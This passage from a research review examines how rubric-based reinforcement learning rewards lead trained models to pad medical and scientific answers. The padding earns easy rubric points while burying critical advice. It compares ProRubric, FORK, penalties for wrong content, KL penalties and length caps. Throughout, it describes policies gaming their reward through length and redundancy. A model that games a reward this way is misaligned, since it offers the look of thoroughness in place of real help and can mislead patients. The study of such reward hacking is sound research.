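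The version with partial credit is even better evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. It uses ProRubric's paragraphs but lets the judge award a group anything from 0 to 3. Its answers were almost as long as the ordinary policy's, yet it scored 10 points higher on the physician criteria, so brevity didn't cause the improvement.

When the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no points for formatting or duplicate items, and deducted points for needless tests, the policy wrote slightly more and scored slightly worse. Removing ProRubric's failure clauses lowered its score from 36.8 to 34.5, so most of its advantage came from no longer scoring each criterion separately and summing the scores.

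These results held up fairly well with other models. GPT-5.6-luna, which is from a different model family, also scored the grouped criteria about 8 points above the ordinary sum. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the ordinary sum scored 29.5, ProRubric 45.8 and the single overall grade 47.6. In science, however, ProRubric recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost on a similar set of quality criteria, while methods that kept the original criteria separate in meaning and changed only how the judge combined them recovered at most 3.2. ProRubric's rewritten paragraphs may matter more in science because the criteria require actual derivations, which may be hard for a judge to check in bulk.

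The researchers conclude that "length is the vehicle, not the cause." Calling length the vehicle implies that it mediates the damage. If it does, preventing the extra length should prevent at least some of the damage, but halving the limit apparently didn't, possibly because the policy filled the smaller space with the same kind of easy items. It kept most of its coverage with 42% less text, which means that much of the text it cut had earned few points.

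### Why length may still be part of the cause

Even with the halved limit, answers were 6,800 characters long, 2.3 times the length of the base model's. If most of the damage occurs between 3,000 and 6,800 characters, removing text beyond that range would help little. This is plausible because the physician criteria are pass-or-fail, so an answer that buries an emergency referral fails at both 6,800 and 11,700 characters.

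Some of those criteria also directly penalize excess text, as in the feverish baby example described earlier. ProRubric's answer to that message passed both physician criteria at 5,277 characters, about half the length of the ordinary policy's failed answer. So an answer of that length can pass, but we can't tell from one example how often it does.

The experiment also didn't compare training with and without a length penalty. Every version trained with a rubric judge had the deduction for long answers, which starts at 4,096 tokens and reaches 0.5 at the usual limit. Without that deduction, the ordinary policy might have written even more, and its answers might have been worse.

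It's also unclear why the halved limit shortened answers so much. The new limit of 4,096 tokens is roughly 16,000 characters, well above the ordinary policy's average answer length. Answers to the training prompts may have been longer than those to the test questions. Or the lower limit may have made the deduction start at a shorter length, in which case nearly every answer lost some reward for its length.

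#### When answers stay near their original length

Another set of runs suggests that length plays a larger role than the researchers think. In these runs, they added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's word choices move away from the base model's.

| Reward | Strength of KL penalty | Physician criteria | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
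| Weighted sum | 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric | 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric | 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

The researchers argue that the stronger penalty protects the weighted-sum policy only by stopping it from learning. But under the weaker penalty, that policy had already lost most of its coverage gain (27.7 versus 26.6 for the base model), and its physician score was still very low. Under the stronger penalty, coverage was slightly higher, answers were a third as long, and the physician score was 21 points higher. Across these two runs, the damage tracked length much more closely than coverage.

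A KL penalty restrains everything about the policy's writing, so this doesn't prove that length did the harm. The small rise in coverage also depends on the judge, since Doubao-lite's scores showed a small fall. Still, all four policies fit the idea that the damage is greatest when answers grow well beyond their original length.

ProRubric with the weaker penalty gave the most encouraging result. It covered as much as the policy with the halved limit (30.5 compared with 30.4) but scored 21 points higher on the physician criteria, with answers about 1,900 characters shorter. With the stronger penalty, where both rewards produced short answers, ProRubric's lead over the weighted sum shrank to 4.3 points, below the minimum of 5 that the researchers had set in advance. How the reward combines criteria may matter less when the policy has little room to add material.

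#### A weighted sum with one more criterion

The researchers also kept the weighted sum and added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address what was asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. The physician score rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as when they grouped the original criteria. Coverage didn't fall, and answers were only 9% shorter.

The new criterion carried as much weight as an average ProRubric group, which in the accident rubric would be about 58 points, or a fifth of the new total. A weighted sum can therefore recover some quality if it includes a heavily weighted criterion for focus. This weakens the argument that summing is the main problem, although the researchers caution that the new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physician criteria.

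Failures on this criterion seem to have depended mainly on extra text. The training judge failed 54.0% of the base model's answers on it. The failure rate rose to 81.7% when the researchers added terms from the rubric, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the answer's key sentence. Among answers with added detail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about two-thirds of the failures it reviewed as unjustified. The training judge was therefore too harsh on extra detail, but training against it still improved the answers.

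Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate example answers that had scored well on the rubrics brought its coverage close to ProRubric's and raised its physician score to 66.3, above the base model's. Training on rubric-selected examples therefore doesn't necessarily damage answers. The study did not report how long that model's medical answers were, which limits what we can conclude about length.

### Paying only for needed, correct sentences

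Ryu and colleagues changed the reward more directly in *Eat Your Precision*. A rubric score measures recall, while precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their reward, FORK, requires a judge to decide during training which sentences are necessary, and this is harder than checking a list of criteria.

The judge first matches sentences to the criteria they help satisfy. Each satisfied criterion has one credit, split equally among its matching sentences, so three sentences that make the same point get a third each. The judge then sets the minimum credit a sentence needs to count as necessary in that answer, and marks later sentences that only repeat earlier ones. It separately checks whether each sentence is correct.

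FORK combines precision, $P$, and recall, $R$, into an F-score:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, precision and recall count equally, and higher values give recall more weight. The score is low if either is low, so a policy can't make up for very poor precision with more coverage.

In an invented example, a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and every sentence is correct. The first answer has six sentences. Two satisfy one criterion each and get a credit of 1 each. Three repeat the same advice to see a doctor, which satisfies a third criterion, and get 1/3 each. The last contributes nothing and gets 0. Five sentences meet a minimum credit of 0.3, but two of them are repeats, so only three are necessary.

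| Answer | Recall | Precision | Coverage reward | FORK reward, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six sentences, three of them necessary | 0.60 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Only the three necessary sentences | 0.60 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Four necessary sentences and ten surplus ones | 0.80 | 4/14 = 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The coverage reward is highest for the longest answer and equal for the other two. FORK gives the shortest answer the highest reward, but adding a fourth necessary sentence would still raise the three-sentence answer's reward from 0.75 to 0.89.

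"Necessary" here means necessary for satisfying the rubric. A sentence that helps the reader but matches no criterion gets no credit, so FORK can discourage useful content that the rubric's author didn't foresee. When Ryu and colleagues deleted sentences from 40 of the base model's answers, starting with those the credits marked as unnecessary, recall barely fell until they had removed 40% of the text. This is good evidence that the credits identify text that isn't needed to satisfy the rubric, but it doesn't show that a patient could do without that text.

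#### What happened in training

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with several rewards on the same medical prompts. GPT-5.4, which had no role in training, graded the results. It counted wins by comparing each trained model's answers with the base model's, without seeing the rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Average characters | Wins over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
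| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, $\beta=1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK won 68.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the original coverage reward and 10.6% for OnlineRubrics, a method that keeps adding criteria during training. The paper's abstract gives the 10.6% as the original reward's result, so it understates FORK's advantage over that reward.

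FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than the standard policy's, and its recall was 3.2 points lower. With $\beta$ set to 1.25, answers were 2.1 times shorter and recall was 35.8%, matching the standard reward. More than half of the standard policy's text was therefore unnecessary for its rubric score.

FORK's loss of recall was larger on broad questions. On ResearchQA, the benchmark of scholarly questions, its recall was 58.9%, compared with 64.4% for the standard reward. GPT-5.4 still preferred FORK's answers to the base model's 67.1% of the time.

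#### How much of the gain comes from a judge that values conciseness?

Ryu and colleagues used the judging instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, which favor concise and accurate answers. FORK trains a policy to meet nearly the same requirements. The ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, show where FORK has an advantage.

| Quality | Base model | Standard coverage | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.73 |
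| Factual correctness | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Conciseness | 5.58 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| Relevance | 5.95 | 4.05 | 5.87 |
| Safety | 5.46 | 4.98 | 6.06 |
| Overall | 4.94 | 3.29 | 5.20 |

The standard policy's conciseness rating was close to the minimum, which probably explains much of its failure. Conciseness can't explain why FORK beat the base model, because FORK's answers were 45% longer and rated less concise. They were also rated more complete and safer.

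The researchers repeated the comparison with judging instructions from another study. FORK's win rate rose to 84.8%, so its advantage over the base model doesn't depend on the original wording. The results are more surprising for their other rewards, two of which also combined precision with recall but measured precision using a list of faults for each question, written either before or during training.

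| Reward | Average characters | Wins, original instructions | Wins, other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORK, $\beta=1$ | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% |
| Overall preference | 3,584 | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| Faults listed during training | 6,699 | 14.3% | 65.2% |
| Faults listed before training | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% |

The policies with long answers went from losing heavily to winning easily. The original instructions therefore probably penalized length much more heavily, though the two sets of instructions may differ in other ways.

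Ryu and colleagues left the standard coverage policy out of this second test because it had done so badly in the first. But another policy's win rate rose from 20.7% under the original instructions to 88.6% under the second test's, so results from the first test are a poor guide to the second. The standard policy might have beaten the base model too. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of the gap between 3.1% and 68.0% reflects better answers and how much reflects the judge's instructions.

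The share of criteria that answers meet is a measure that doesn't rely on the judge's overall preference. With $\beta$ at 1.25, FORK's answers met 42.9% of absence-based criteria, compared with 40.4% for the base model and 37.2% for the standard policy. They met 34.9% of presence-based criteria, close to the standard policy's 35.3%. FORK therefore shortened answers and also modestly reduced some specific faults.

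### Deducting points for wrong content

Penalizing errors also reduces the expected reward for extra text. The usual scoring gives zero whether an answer omits a required fact or gets it wrong, so a wrong guess loses nothing. In ConRub-Med, Zhu and colleagues award +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. If a policy adds a claim with a 40% chance of being right and a 60% chance of being wrong, its expected score on that criterion rises by 0.4 under the usual scoring but falls by 0.2 under theirs. With the penalty, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more likely to be right than wrong.

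Qwen3-4B was trained on 5,166 prompts with each scoring method. Late in training, answers averaged 4,738 tokens with the new scoring, 9% fewer than the 5,223 with the usual scoring. The average score across six medical benchmarks rose from 49.26 to 51.51.

About half of that rise came from one benchmark, PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts and checks the chosen option. The base model scored 76.4 on it, the model trained with the usual scoring got 64.8, and the model trained with the new scoring got 71.6. Five of the six benchmarks check a choice or short answer, so the average is weak evidence on whether long answers improved.

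HealthBench Hard is the exception, and its score rose from 32.71 to 36.40. Because its rubrics tend to reward length, a higher score with slightly shorter answers is more convincing than the same gain with longer ones. But the lengths were measured on training prompts, and the length of benchmark answers may have changed differently.

Training reward was lower with the new scoring, at about 0.75 compared with 0.78 to 0.80. Zhu and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that the usual scoring encourages reward hacking. But the two rewards have different scales. If 4% of an answer's criteria are wrong, the new scoring gives the answer 0.04 less than the usual scoring does, which is enough to account for a typical gap. The lower reward alone is therefore not evidence of better training.

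The comparison is also limited because Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, and both versions lost reward for answers over 6,144 tokens. The new scoring produced more answers that reached the maximum length (556 compared with 510), although its answers were shorter on average. It also didn't repair a severe loss in instruction following. On a standard test, the base model scored 87.25, the model trained with the usual scoring 45.29, and the one trained with the new scoring 44.36. Adding comparisons between answers with tied rewards raised the last score to 74.68 and shortened answers further, but barely changed the medical average.

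### Capping length or changing what earns points

A length cap can leave the incentive to pad in place. Ryu and colleagues' standard policy had a 2,000-token limit, and its average answer was nearly that long. In one example about coughs and allergies, it answers the question, signs off, and then starts answering again, several times over. A lower cap would have removed some of this text, but the reward would still have favored filling the space that remained.

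Length limits can still prevent runaway growth in responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), removing the length penalty from a rubric-based reward made responses grow without a matching gain in correctness. But the limit needs to apply to the right text. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), penalizing the length of a model's reasoning before it answered lowered its CL-bench score from 24.6 to 20.91. That drop is weak evidence about the effect of shortening the answer itself, because the model may have needed the reasoning to solve the tasks.

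Changing what earns points addresses the incentive, but if length changes too, its role is harder to isolate. FORK removed unneeded sentences and shortened answers at the same time, so either could have improved the judge's verdict. *SERPO* (2026), which has a model revise its rubrics as it trains, has the same problem. Without the revisions, answers were 2.29 times as long as the base model's and scored lower than with the full method, but the rubrics also differed, so length may not explain the lower scores.

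ProRubric with partial credit separates length from quality most clearly, since quality improved while average length hardly changed. Part of the damage therefore comes from what the policy writes, regardless of length. The remaining gap of about 18 points to the base model could come from length, from the easy points that ProRubric still allows, or from both.

A more decisive experiment would train one policy with the weighted sum and another with ProRubric, limiting both to around 750 tokens, roughly the base model's usual length. If only the weighted-sum policy got worse, the reward would be causing damage without extra length. If neither got worse, the damage would require extra length, even though the reward creates the incentive for it. In the nearest existing case, experts preferred Goel and colleagues' length-limited research plans to the base model's. But that study had no policy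 trained without the limit, so it can't show whether the limit was the reason.
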